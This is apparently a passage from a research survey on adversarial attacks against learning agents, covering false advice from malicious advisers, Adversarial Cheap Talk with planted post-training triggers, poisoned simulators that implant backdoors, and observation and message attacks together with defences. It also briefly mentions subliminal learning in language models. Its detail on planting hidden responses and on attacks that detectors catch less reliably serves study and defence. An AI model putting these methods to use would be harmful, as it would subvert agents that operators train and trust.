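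Suppose a student has two neighbours, an honest one that scores 1 and a liar that scores 0, and each score rests on a single reward, so that Δ = 1. The student picks the liar 38% of the time at ε = 1 and 49% of the time at ε = 0.1. If one false reward raised the liar's score to 1, both figures would rise to 50%. The liar gains little only because the student was already choosing almost at random.

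Longer reward histories solve this problem if the liar can falsify only one reward. If each score is the average of 100 rewards, Δ falls to 0.01, and at ε = 0.1 the student picks the liar only 0.7% of the time. But a liar that reports its own history can falsify all 100 rewards and bring that back to 50%. To guard against that, the definition would have to count the whole adviser as one record, which puts Δ back at 1.

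Noise also hides small differences. With the same 100 rewards and ε = 0.1, a liar that gave enough good advice to score 0.9 would get 38% of the requests. The guarantee also weakens with use, because m selections at ε use a budget of mε. The method stops all communication when the budget runs out, which limits the damage but also the useful advice. According to the survey, when some neighbours were malicious, agents that used the method earned more reward and learned faster than agents that asked every neighbour. The method never identifies the malicious agents, so students may keep asking them.

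Hossain, La and colleagues (2023) object in *BRNES* that a strategic attacker can exploit the noise. The best evidence is PeLPA, an attack from *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hossain and La, 2023) that conceals false Q-values within privacy noise. In that experiment, however, the advisers added the noise, so the attacker could bias its own, whereas in the selection method the student adds the noise and advisers can't control it. PeLPA therefore doesn't show that the selection method fails, though a dishonest adviser with a good enough record could still defeat it.

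### Asking nearby agents and discounting the answer

BRNES stands for Byzantine Robust Neighbor Experience Sharing. It accepts that some false advice will get through and tries to limit the effect. On each visit to a state, an agent goes through four steps:

1. It decides whether to ask for advice, based on how often it has visited the state and how many requests it has left.
2. If it asks, it sends the request to every agent within a zone around its position. The more crowded the grid, the smaller the zone.
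3. It averages the Q-values it receives for each action, and mixes the result into its own: Q ← wQ + (1 − w) × advice, with w = 0.85.
4. It takes an action and makes the usual Q-learning update for that action, with α = 0.1.

Agents start every episode in random positions, so an attacker cannot rely on staying close to one victim. This helps against an attack on a particular agent, but it does not reduce the overall share of false advice. With four attackers among ten agents, four of an honest agent's nine potential advisers are hostile, and on average random placement puts a hostile adviser in the agent's zone as often as an honest one.

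Honest advisers also disguise their Q-values for privacy. For each of the four actions, an adviser sends the true value with probability e^(ε/4) / (3 + e^(ε/4)), and otherwise sends its value for one of the other three actions. The main experiments use ε = 1, so an adviser sends the true value only 30% of the time, compared with 25% if it picked one of the four values at random. Honest advice therefore gives a rough idea of how good a state is, but little information about which action is best.

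Hossain and colleagues compared BRNES with two other systems. In AdhocTD, agents ask for advice about states they have rarely visited, with no protection against lies. DA-RL, from *Differential Advising in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), lets an adviser draw on its experience of a slightly different state, such as one where one more neighbouring cell contains an obstacle. It borrows from differential privacy to speed up learning, not to provide security. The attackers shuffled their Q-values among the four actions and added noise about as large as the highest reward. The table gives the average learning time, in seconds, before the agents reached the goal.

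| Grid and agents | Attackers | AdhocTD | DA-RL | BRNES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 × 5, 5 agents) | 0% | 91.3 | 699.7 | 552.4 |
| | 20% | 3,125.1 | 776.5 | 584.9 |
| | 40% | 4,170.2 | 970.1 | 754.2 |
| Medium (10 × 10, 10 agents) | 0% | 750.2 | 1,032.7 | 1,188.9 |
| | 30% | 14,845.5 | 2,470.1 | 1,598.2 |
| | 40% | 15,640.1 | 2,660.2 | 1,877.8 |
| Large (30 × 30, 20 agents) | 0% | 45,487.5 | 71,479.4 | 61,693.8 |
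| | 30% | 164,852.8 | 95,172.9 | 73,740.8 |
| | 40% | 245,425.7 | 146,295.7 | 103,787.3 |

On the medium grid, BRNES took 58% longer than AdhocTD (439 seconds more) when no agents attacked, but was 8.3 times as fast (13,762 seconds less) when 40% of them did. A designer who cares only about expected time should therefore choose BRNES over AdhocTD if the chance of such an attack is above about 3%. This threshold is 12% for the small grid and 10% for the large one.

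Comparing BRNES with AdhocTD exaggerates the contribution of the zones and the weighting. DA-RL has neither, yet with 40% attackers it took 2,660 seconds, compared with 15,640 for AdhocTD, and BRNES was only 1.4 times as fast as DA-RL. BRNES does extra computation, but it also needed fewer episodes. With 30% attackers on the medium grid, its Q-values converged in under 200 episodes, compared with about 400 for DA-RL and 900 for AdhocTD. Hossain and colleagues did not remove one part of BRNES at a time, so their results don't separate the effect of the zones from that of the weighting. They also did not test the 2020 selection method that they criticise.

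### How much the weighting protects

A w of 0.85 suggests that advice makes up 15% of an estimate. That is correct for a single mixing step, but the agent mixes in more advice each time it asks, and the effect accumulates. Let q be the agent's estimate for an action, A the advice and T the learning target. One visit changes q to:

(1 − α) [wq + (1 − w)A] + αT

Suppose that A and T stay fixed, and that the agent asks for advice and takes this action at every visit. The estimate then settles at the value that another visit would leave unchanged. In that value, the weight of the advice is:

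(1 − α)(1 − w) / (1 − (1 − α)w)

With w = 0.85 and α = 0.1, this is 0.135 / 0.235, or 57%, which leaves only 43% for the agent's own experience. The estimate covers 93% of the distance to its final value in ten visits.

If every adviser reported that going right at the junction was worth nothing, the agent's estimate of that move's value would settle at about 0.62, even though its own experience correctly indicated 1.458. Going left, which is worth 1, would then look better. Averaging limits the harm when only some advisers lie. For example, four liars among nine advisers would have a combined long-run weight of 26%.

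The learning rate matters as much as w. Lowering α to 0.01, as a designer might do late in training, would raise the weight of advice to 94%. To keep that weight at 15% with α = 0.1, w would have to be about 0.98. The agents that PeLPA attacked used the same kind of mixture with w = 0.9. At α = 0.1, this gives advice a long-run weight of 47%, which may help explain why the attack did so much damage.

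Advice has even more influence on the value of an action the agent seldom takes. BRNES mixes advice into the values of all four actions, but experience corrects only the value of the action taken. With the exploration rate of 0.08 used in the experiments, an agent takes each of the three actions it does not prefer on about 2% of visits to a state, and for those actions the long-run weight of advice is about 99%. The agent will try an overrated action and receive its real reward, but it rarely tries an underrated one, so lies that make a good action look bad can last longer than lies that make a bad action look good.

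In practice, both A and T change. T includes the agent's estimate for the next state, which false advice can also distort, so the total effect may be larger than these figures. But honest advisers improve as they learn, which moves A closer to the truth. The effect also depends on how often advice arrives. If the agent received advice on only one visit in ten, the advice's long-run weight for an action taken on every visit would fall from 57% to about 12%.

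That makes the rule for asking important, and the printed version is puzzling. The agent calculates

P = (1/√n) × budget factor

where n is its number of visits to the state and the budget factor falls from 1 to 0 as it uses up its requests. P is zero unless n is between 100 and 100,000. Hossain and colleagues explain that P is higher for states the agent has seldom visited, which is true within those limits. But the printed algorithm has the agent ask when 0 < P < κ, with κ = 0.1. With a full budget, P is below 0.1 only when n is above 100. As printed, then, an agent requests no advice about a state for its first hundred visits, and after that requests it every time.

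Reversing the inequality would not fix this, because P would exceed 0.1 only below 100 visits, where the rule sets it to zero. The explanation would make sense if the agent asked with probability P. It would then ask on one visit in ten at n = 100 and one in a hundred at n = 10,000, giving advice a long-run weight of about 12% and 1.3% respectively. If the program follows the printed condition, the weight is 57% once an agent knows a state well, when it least needs advice. The published source code should show which rule the experiments used.

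### Advisers worth disbelieving

BRNES gives every adviser the same weight, however often it has lied. The method in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a separate trust value, which can become negative, for each adviser. The advisers, called experts in the paper, judge which of two runs was better, and the agent fits a reward function to their answers.

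When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, provided the learner knows which is which. An adviser that lies unpredictably is much less useful. Suppose an adviser is asked which of two runs is better, and each is equally likely to be. Each answer carries one bit of information if the adviser is always right or always wrong, but only 0.19 bits if it reverses a random quarter of its answers, and none if it reverses a random half.

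The method, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), models the probability that expert k prefers run i to run j as:

σ(tₖ [R(i) − R(j)])

R(i) is the total reward that the learned function assigns to run i, and tₖ is the trust in expert k. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. Suppose the total reward of run i is 2 higher than that of the run it is compared with. An expert with a trust of 1 should prefer run i 88% of the time, one with a trust of 0 half the time, and one with a trust of −1 only 12% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function and all the trust values together to fit the experts' answers. Trust in an expert rises when the expert's answers agree with the current reward function and falls when they conflict with it. The experts do not have to judge the same pairs, because all their answers are used to fit one reward function.

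Two opposite explanations always fit the answers equally well. Suppose three people prefer the run to the right at the junction and one prefers the run to the left. The formula gives these answers the same probability whether right is better and the fourth person is lying, or left is better and the other three are lying. This is because changing the sign of every reward difference and every trust value leaves the formula's output unchanged.

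Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with a reward function that is zero everywhere and equal trust in every expert. The first updates weight all answers equally, so the majority determines the direction of the reward function, and the trust values adjust to match. They tested this on 500 artificial runs with a known true reward. Each of four simulated experts compared 256 pairs drawn from a separate group of runs. The table shows how often, over 200 repetitions, the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one.

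| Experts | Large random starting rewards | Starting rewards of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 answering at random | 18% | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 always adversarial | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 always adversarial | 62.5% | 0% |

With three reliable experts and one adversary, the zero start gave average trust values of about 0.84 for the reliable experts and −0.84 for the adversary, so the method used the adversary's advice nearly as much as that of each reliable expert. With ten experts, the method found the right direction in about 99% of runs whenever reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. A tie gave results close to chance, and an adversarial majority reversed the reward. Experts who answered at random had much less effect because their answers did not consistently favor either direction.

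The researchers also tested an adversary that reversed only some of its answers, alongside three reliable experts. The learner's trust in this adversary settled near zero when it reversed half its answers at random, and became slightly positive when it reversed a quarter. The method still found the right direction every time. Such an adversary therefore does little harm in this setting, but its answers also do little to help the learner.

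Better rewards also led to better behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues added TTP to PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns from comparisons and treats all experts alike. They trained agents on simulated control tasks with one adversary among four experts. In Sweep-Into, a manipulation task, agents with TTP succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent that received the true reward. PEBBLE alone stayed near zero, as did MCP, a method for handling corrupted comparisons. RIME, which tries to identify unreliable comparisons, reached about half of TTP's success rate. In Cheetah-Run, where an agent learns to run, TTP scored about 800 and the best of these alternatives scored 570. RIME and MCP look for individual bad comparisons without tracking which expert made them, so they were not designed to handle an expert who lies persistently.

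An adversary could be more useful than an expert who answered at random. In Walker-Walk, a walking task, agents that learned from 500 comparisons by two reliable experts, two random ones and one adversary scored 533. Replacing the adversary with a third random expert lowered the score to 263. The adversary was more useful than the random expert in three of four such tests, but each test had only five runs per setting, and the advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

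The method depends on reliable experts outnumbering adversarial ones, so an attacker who can register under several names could reverse the reward. A single adviser could also lie consistently until its trust turned negative and then start telling the truth. The method would invert its truthful answers until enough of them accumulated for its trust to recover. The experiments used random lies, so they don't show how much harm a well-timed switch could do.

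Negative trust also helps less when there are more than two possible answers. If an agent has four actions and only one is best, learning that a recommendation is wrong still leaves three possibilities. Even so, Hosseini and colleagues note that Yamagata and colleagues (2021) had already benefited from systematically wrong trainers that recommended actions.

Some advisers also disagree honestly because they have different values. The method assumes that everyone judges by the same underlying reward, so it may treat such a person as an adversary. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing that person's answers could override legitimate preferences. A negative trust value makes the agent learn to do the opposite of what a minority wants, whereas ignoring the minority only leaves its preferences out of the reward function.

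## Messages that carry no information about the task

False advice works when the adviser appears to know something the learner doesn't. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2022), by Lu, Willi and colleagues, studies an attacker without that advantage. The attacker can only add a message to what the victim observes, and it computes the message from a state the victim already sees in full. Someone who understood the task could ignore the message and lose nothing, but a neural network that is still learning may not be able to ignore it.

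### The cheap talk MDP

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes "cheap talk", a term from game theory, as communication that is costless and does not enter the payoff directly. Cheap talk can still matter in the usual games because each player has private information to reveal or misrepresent, but the sender in Lu and colleagues' model has no private information.

Their cheap talk MDP adds three components to the usual five: a set of possible messages M, a function f that assigns one message to each state, and an objective J for the attacker. In state s the victim observes the pair (s, f(s)) and chooses its action from that. The attacker chooses f before the victim starts to train and then leaves it alone. It therefore cannot:

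- hide or overwrite any part of the true state, as stronger attackers do;
- change the rewards or what the victim's actions lead to;
- change the meaning of its messages during training, or add randomness to them;
- see the victim's actions or the parameters of its policy.

Without the ban on changing or random messages, an attacker could stop a tabular learner from learning anything by sending a new message on every visit. Each visit would then lead to a table entry still at its starting value.

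### Why a table is immune

Lu and colleagues prove two limits on this attacker. First, it has no effect on the training of a tabular learner whose starting values do not depend on the message.

The agent at the junction shows why. Suppose the attacker labels the junction and C2 "red", and C1 and C3 "green". With two possible messages, the agent's table grows from five entries to ten. But each square always has the same label, so the agent uses only five of the ten. It never uses its entries for a green junction or a red C1, for example. The five it uses start at zero, as they did without the attacker.

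From there, the two agents' entries continue to match. If the entries match before an update, the agents choose the same action (given the same random exploration), and the environment returns the same reward and next state because the message affects neither. Both agents then have the same target, so their entries still match after the update. The attacked agent's estimate for going right exceeds 1 on the ninth trip, as before.

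Without the premise about starting values, the attacker could exploit differences between them. For example, if the table started with a value of 5 for turning left at a red junction and 0 at a green one, the attacker could pick the worse start by picking the colour.

The other result is that any learner guaranteed to reach an optimal policy still reaches one when it receives these messages. Each state has exactly one message, so the pairs (s, f(s)) form an MDP with the same transitions and rewards as the original, and the guarantee applies to that MDP too. The guarantee doesn't cover speed, so the attacker might still delay the learner. It also doesn't determine which optimal policy the learner finds. At γ = 0.794 the two routes from the junction are worth almost exactly the same to the victim, but an attacker who collects tolls on one of them would care which one the victim takes.

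### What a network shares

Neural networks break the premise that each state has its own entry. A very small network is enough to see the effect. Let the agent keep its five numbers, w, and add two shared ones, u, which weight the message for "left" and for "right" (moving along the corridor counts as going right):

Q(s, a) = w(s, a) + u(a) × message

After each step, every number involved changes by α × error × its input. The error is the target minus the old estimate, and the input is 1 for w and the message for u. All seven numbers start at zero, so the starting values still do not depend on the message.

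The attacker sends −1 at the junction, 1 at C3 and 0 elsewhere. The agent's first trip to the right ends with the reward of 2 at C3. With α = 0.5, the update adds 1 to C3's own number and 1 to the shared weight for going right. At the junction, where the message is −1, the estimate for going right falls from 0 to −1. The agent now prefers to turn left, even though the only reward it found in the corridor was positive.

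If the message at the junction had been 1, the same update would have raised that estimate to 1 and given the agent a reason to go back, so the channel can help the agent as easily as harm it.

The effect of this push is temporary. A second trip to the right raises the estimate to −0.25, and with enough exploration the agent learns the correct values. A deep network has many more shared parameters and isn't guaranteed to recover, but an attacker can't work out by hand which messages will do lasting damage, so it has to search for them.

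### Training the attacker

The search, which Lu and colleagues call Adversarial Cheap Talk (ACT), uses two nested learning loops. The inner loop trains victims, and the outer loop improves the message function, a network with parameters φ. The outer loop uses evolution strategies, which try random variations and move towards those that score well.

1. Create many copies of φ, each with a little random noise added.
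2. Give each copy a new, untrained victim, and train that victim from start to finish with the copy's messages attached to every observation.
3. Score each copy by the victim's mean reward over the whole training run. An attacker wants this to be low, so its score is the negative.
4. Move φ towards the copies with the best scores, and start again with new victims.

Suppose φ were a single number. Raising it by 0.1 gives a victim with a mean reward of 150, and lowering it by 0.1 gives one with a mean reward of 170. The attacker's scores are then −150 and −170. Its score rises by 20 when φ rises by 0.2, so the attacker increases φ. Calculating this slope with calculus would require tracing the effect of φ through every update in the victim's training. Evolution strategies need only the score at the end, so the length of the run does not matter.

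This makes ACT a form of opponent shaping, in which one party influences how another learns instead of just responding to what it does. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the idea to language models playing simple repeated games. In those games, however, the shaper is a player whose moves affect the other player's rewards.

### Planting a response for later

In a second version of the attack, the attacker uses one message function, φ, during training and another, ψ, after the victim's policy is fixed. The attacker aims to make the victim develop a response to certain messages during training and to trigger that response later.

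The small network at the junction already has such a weakness. Once it has learned the correct values, its estimates there are:

left = 0.5 − 0.5 × message

right = 1.64 + 0.18 × message

With the training message of −1, these give 1 and 1.46, both correct, and the agent goes right. If the attacker sends −2, they become 1.5 and 1.28, and the agent goes left. The agent's earlier performance would not have revealed this problem.

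Neither proof protects against this, because both assume that f stays the same. Even a tabular learner is partly vulnerable. If it receives a message it has never seen in a given state, it looks up an unused table entry, where every action still has its starting value. The attacker could make such an agent act without using what it has learned, but couldn't steer it towards a chosen action if the starting values are equal. An attacker can steer an agent that uses a network, because the network extrapolates from the messages it has seen.

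To find a good pair of functions, ACT trains a victim with φ, freezes the victim, switches to ψ and scores the result by the attacker's goal. It then adjusts both functions together. According to the project page for *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (2023), ψ can be used only once on each trained victim and has no access to that victim's parameters. The training messages must therefore produce a similar response in every victim, regardless of its random initial parameters.

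### What the victims did

Lu and colleagues tested the attack on three control tasks. In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. In Pendulum, it swings a weight up and balances it there, and in Reacher, it moves a jointed arm to a target. Lu and colleagues also trained helpful message functions, which they call allies, by reversing the sign of the score. The table describes the behaviour shown on the project page.

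| Task | Harmful messages in training | Helpful messages in training | Planted response, used after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Balances the pole but often hits the edge before 200 steps | Balances for 200 steps | Holds the cart at a position the attacker chooses |
| Pendulum | Spins instead of balancing | Balances upright | Holds the pendulum near an angle the attacker chooses |
| Reacher | Spins instead of heading for the target | Reaches the target | Reaches for the attacker's target instead |

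The experiments also included MinAtar Breakout, a simplified version of the Atari game. Lu and colleagues present most results as learning curves, with few exact scores, so it is hard to compare the size of the damage with figures such as Lei's for false Q-values.

The researchers attribute the harm to interference in the victim's function approximation, where an update that improves the network's output in one state makes it worse in another. Helpful messages work by giving the network useful features. In both cases the victims' actions correlated strongly with the messages, which they take as a sign that the messages influenced the policy. That is weak evidence on its own, since the message and the action both depend on the state and would probably correlate anyway. The planted responses are much better evidence, because the victim's parameters were fixed and the agent immediately began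 to pursue a different goal when only the messages changed. Until then it had generally performed well, so an operator who watched only its reward would have had no warning.

### What the attacker needs beforehand

The attacker has very little access to its real victim, but it needs a lot of preparation. It has to train a new simulated victim from scratch for every variation of the message function it tries. This requires a simulator of the task, the reward function, and enough knowledge of the victim's learning algorithm to train realistic copies.

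Victims train quickly on a task as small as Cartpole, but if a search on a larger task needed a million victims and each took an hour to train, one machine would need about 114 years. The runs can proceed in parallel, and a better search might need far fewer victims, but the total computation still rises with the computation needed to train each one. An attacker also can't easily replace the simulation with practice on the real target. McMahan and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn to manipulate a fixed policy by interfering with it and watching what happens, with each step providing some evidence. With ACT, one trial is an entire training run, and a real victim may train only once.

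The most plausible targets are therefore agents that many people train in the same way on a public simulator and that receive some of their inputs from an outside party. An attacker could practice on exact copies of the setup. Against other agents, the attack's success depends heavily on how well a message function transfers to a victim with a different network or learning algorithm.

### Larger agents

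No one appears to have published a direct test of ACT on larger agents since 2025. In the closest recent work, *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the attacker has more power than in ACT. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted responses to a trigger in agents that learned simulated robot control in MuJoCo, Atari games and tasks for real robots, without seeing or changing the agents' rewards. In the MuJoCo tasks, the trigger was a flag added to the end of the state, which looks just like a cheap talk message.

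The flag works differently because the attacker also controls the simulator. The simulator shows the flag on about 1% of steps. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator continues as normal. If not, it replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones, which usually lowers the agent's reward, so obeying the flag is the best policy. In three MuJoCo tasks, the trained agents obeyed the flag 92% to 99% of the time, and they did about as well as unpoisoned agents when the flag was absent.

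A better learning algorithm should reduce the harm from cheap talk messages, but it would make the victim of a poisoned simulator easier to control. Cheap talk messages harm training only because the victim learns imperfectly, whereas Rathbun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal in their poisoned simulator obeys the trigger.

Subliminal learning in language models is a looser parallel. A model prompted to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those numbers sometimes develops a preference for cats too. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found similar effects with colour preferences. As with cheap talk, data that seems unrelated to a behaviour changes it through shared parameters. But this is fine-tuning on text, not reinforcement learning, and nobody optimised the numbers to have that effect. The result may also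 depend on the training method. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

### Removing irrelevant inputs

If the designer knows which inputs are messages and that the agent can see the full state without them, the simplest defence is to delete them. This does not lower the best achievable performance. Usually the designer is less certain and needs a way to tell which inputs matter.

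Irrelevant inputs can seriously harm an agent's performance even when no one has designed them to do so. In *Discovering What You Can Control*, Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) added meaningless inputs to standard control tasks. In a hard version of Reacher, an agent's score fell from 748 with six such inputs to 12 with fifty. Their defence has the agent act at random for a while, then keeps only the inputs that change in response to its actions. With this filter, the agent scored 929 despite the fifty extra inputs, compared with 925 for an agent that received only the true state. The filter matched the performance of the true-state agent in eleven of twelve settings.

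The filter would probably not stop cheap talk. The extra inputs in these experiments changed independently of the agent, whereas a cheap talk message depends on the state, which the agent's actions change. When the agent at the junction moves to C3, its message changes from −1 to 1, so the filter would keep the message. It would reject an honest report that a gate farther along is open if the agent had no influence over the gate. Liu, Cheng and Bogdan designed the filter to find what an agent can control, but useful advice is often about things the agent can't control.

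*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIBES, a method based on bisimulation. Two situations are bisimilar if every action brings the same rewards in both and leads to equivalent futures. VIBES trains a network to compress its observations into a summary with just enough information to predict rewards and later summaries. On six control tasks with distracting video backgrounds, changing colours and a moving camera, it achieved a mean return of 701, compared with 599 for the next-best method and 277 for DreamerV3, a widely used algorithm that learns to reconstruct whole images.

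The same background can appear behind many different states, so the network can learn that it doesn't matter. But during training, a given state always comes with the same cheap talk message, so the network has no examples from which to learn that the message is irrelevant. The theory doesn't guarantee that the summary will leave the message out, because a summary that keeps everything also satisfies the training objective. To exclude distractions, Freed and colleagues rely on the summary's limited capacity, but they did not test distractions chosen by an adversary.

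The restrictions on the attacker suggest a simpler check against planted responses. Since the training message is a fixed function of the state, a defender can fit a model that predicts it from the other inputs. After training, any message that differs from the prediction is suspicious. The defender could also give the policy the predicted message instead of the real one, which would block the attacker's messages while keeping any useful features the policy depends on. This would not prevent harm during training, and it would be only as reliable as the predictions.

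## False observations and intercepted messages

An agent that receives a cheap talk message still sees the true state, so an attacker who can change the observation itself has a much easier task. Suppose an agent has learned to go left at junction A and right at junction B. The correct move at each junction earns a reward of 1, the other move earns nothing, and the episode ends after one move. If a compromised camera shows junction A when the agent is at B, the agent goes left and earns nothing. Its policy is still optimal for the MDP it learned, but the agent has applied it to the wrong state.

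### The state-adversarial MDP

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this situation as a state-adversarial MDP. This adds to the usual five components a set B(s) for each state s, containing the states that the attacker may show the agent in place of s. The attacker picks one by a fixed rule ν, and the agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The usual rewards and transition probabilities then apply to that action in the true state s. B(s) normally contains only states close to s, such as positions within a sensor's margin of error. In most of the experiments below, the attack budget is the maximum amount by which the attacker may change any one number in the observation.

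If the victim's policy is fixed, finding the most damaging rule ν is an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the states the attacker can show, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. When the attacker shows ŝ in state s, the chance of moving to s′ is

Σₐ π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a)

This is the observation-only case of McMahan and colleagues' result about victims with fixed policies, so a best attack exists and needs no randomness.

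Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, searched for such attacks in practice. They began with a tabular agent in a small grid with one target and several traps. The attacker could only report a cell next to the true one, yet it made the agent repeatedly walk into a trap and never reach the target. A table gave complete protection against fixed cheap talk messages during training, but it gives none here because the false observation makes the agent look up the wrong entry, even though every entry is correct.

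The same approach works on neural networks, with reinforcement learning used to train the attacker. In Ant, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to run, an ordinary agent scored 5,687. Random noise within the attack budget lowered the score only to 5,261, and the strongest earlier attack lowered it to 268. The learned attack, with the same budget, lowered it to −872 because the robot ran in the wrong direction. A test with random noise would have made the policy look much safer than it was.

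### Two junctions that look alike

The defender's problem is harder than the attacker's. Suppose the attacker can make either junction look like the other. Let p be the probability that the agent goes left when it sees A, and q the probability that it goes left when it sees B. The attacker shows whichever junction is worse for the agent, so the agent's expected reward is min(p, q) at A and 1 − max(p, q) at B.

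| Policy | p | q | Worst case at A | Worst case at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left at A, right at B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An optimal policy must do at least as well as every other policy in every state. Here it would have to match "always left" at A and "always right" at B, earning 1 at each. But a policy's worst-case earnings at A and B never add up to more than 1, so no optimal policy exists. Zhang and colleagues (2020) use a three-state example to prove that a state-adversarial MDP may have no optimal policy among those that are stationary (the same at every step) and Markov (dependent only on the current observation). In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. They also show that this can fail in a state-adversarial MDP, and the coin toss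 is an example because every deterministic policy earns nothing in at least one junction.

A designer can still choose the policy with the best worst-case average. If the agent starts at A 70% of the time, that policy is "always left", which averages 0.7 in the worst case. The theorem also doesn't cover agents with memory. An agent that remembered which corridor it took might tell the junctions apart whatever the camera showed.

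### Attacks on trained teams

Teams give an attacker something extra to exploit, because their members have to agree about what they see. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built an attack on this need for agreement. Their Align attack uses only the agents' observations, without their actions, rewards or policies:

1. The attacker records the observations of the compromised agents for a while.
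2. It trains a network to predict each agent's observation from those of the others.
3. At every later step, it changes the observations slightly in the direction that makes these predictions worst.

For example, if three soldiers in a battle game each see a different enemy as the weakest, they no longer concentrate their fire. A second attack, Hadamard, pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions without reading them. With two coordinates and a budget of 0.1, one agent's observation would shift by (0.1, 0.1) and the other's by (0.1, −0.1).

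The researchers tested both attacks in 22 environments: ten tasks where agents gather food on a grid, six robot warehouses and six StarCraft battles. The main experiments used 5,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 worked about as well, whereas an earlier method needed millions. The clearest figures are for the food tasks, where the Align attack made episodes up to 286% longer with the largest budget, on a grid that every agent could see in full. With the smallest budget, episodes in the same task were only 6% longer. In the two tasks where agents saw just one square around themselves, the increase never exceeded 23%, and one team finished up to 10% sooner under weak attacks. Observations that overlap less give the prediction network less information. Hadamard often did better in such tasks, but in three of the six StarCraft battles it had little or no advantage over random noise.

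The Align attack needs little information, but the attacker needs access to many agents. It generally stayed effective when the attacker could alter the observations of at least half the team. AdapAM, the attack in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), alters only one agent's observation at a time. It learns to choose which agent to deceive at each step and which action to induce, based on the state of the game. Its reward is the negative of the team's reward. AdapAM also trains proxy networks to imitate the team, then searches for a small change to the observation that makes the proxy choose the intended action, in the expectation that the real agent will do the same.

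AdapAM attacked teams in eight environments. In the two smaller StarCraft battles, it cut the win rate from 100% to zero when it attacked at every step. In the largest, with 27 units against 30, it cut the win rate from 94% to 28%. A rival attack that altered the observations of all 27 agents reduced it only slightly more, to 23%. The rival's largest change to any number averaged 0.31 to 0.40 across the environments, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for AdapAM. A detector that looks for unlikely actions also detected AdapAM less reliably. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks it catches, was between 0.36 and 0.71 for AdapAM and between 0.82 and 0.92 for the rival.

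Chen and colleagues call their setting strictly black-box because the attacker never sees the team's networks. But while learning, the attacker can override the actions of whichever agent it selects, and it needs to know the state of the game and the team's reward. This access is plausible for someone who can practise on a copy of the system, but it is a much stronger assumption than the one Andam and colleagues make.

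### Messages as observations

Messages are part of what an agent observes, so a false message is a false observation. But an attacker who targets messages often faces different limits from one who targets sensors. An attacker on a sensor usually makes small changes to every number, while an attacker on a communication channel may replace a few messages completely and leave the other messages and the receiver's own sensor readings unchanged.

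Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, trained an attacker of this kind. One member of the team is malicious but moves exactly as it did before, which makes it hard to spot. A network alters each message this agent sends. It is trained by reinforcement learning to lower the team's reward, with a penalty for large changes. In a game where three predators must cooperate to catch prey, the team's return fell by 40% in one version and 33% in another. Before training, the alterations were effectively random noise and had no obvious effect. In a traffic task, the share of successful runs fell from 99.9% to 87.2% on an easy map and from 94.9% to 88.8% on a hard one.

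Standen and colleagues study which messages are worth attacking. Their attacker has full knowledge of the victim's network and calculates how strongly a small change to each incoming message would affect the attacker's objective. It then alters the few messages with the highest sensitivity. The attacker chooses as its victim the agent whose top messages have the largest total sensitivity, and waits to attack until that total passes a threshold.

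They also changed the objective. Earlier attacks tried to make the victim choose any action other than its preferred one, which may do little harm. At the junction from earlier sections, going right is worth 1.458, the toll route 1.4 and going left 1, so an attack that merely changes the choice might reduce the value the agent gets by only 0.058. One alternative is to push the agent towards the action it rates worst, which would reduce the value by 0.458, but it may be harder to make the agent choose that action. A compromise weights each action by how much worse it is than the best, which here gives 11% of the weight to the toll route and 89% to going left.

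In 15 of 30 scenarios, the combined method did more damage than any rival, by an average of 42%. Some teams earned more reward under attack than without it. Standen and colleagues infer that those teams weren't as well trained as the method assumes. If an agent's Q-values are wrong, the action it rates worst may be good.

### Filtering, weighting and voting

Xue and colleagues also built a defence, a filter between sender and receiver. A detector estimates which messages are malicious, and a second network tries to reconstruct the originals. Both learn from examples in which the designer knows which messages the attacker altered. The filter worked well against the attacker it trained on. In the traffic task, it raised the success rate from 87.2% to 96.4% on the easy map and from 88.8% to 93.2% on the hard one.

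The researchers then froze the filter and let the attacker train again. In the predator game, the return fell by around 30% in one version and 20% in the other. A fixed filter is part of the attacker's environment, so the attacker can learn its weaknesses the same way it learned the team's.

Their answer is to treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in a method called ℜ-MACRL. It keeps a growing collection of attackers and filters:

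1. Play every filter against every attacker and record the team's average return.
2. Find the mixture of filters and the mixture of attackers that form a Nash equilibrium of this table.
3. Train a new filter against the mixture of attackers, and a new attacker against the mixture of filters.
4. Add both to the collection and repeat until neither side finds anything better.

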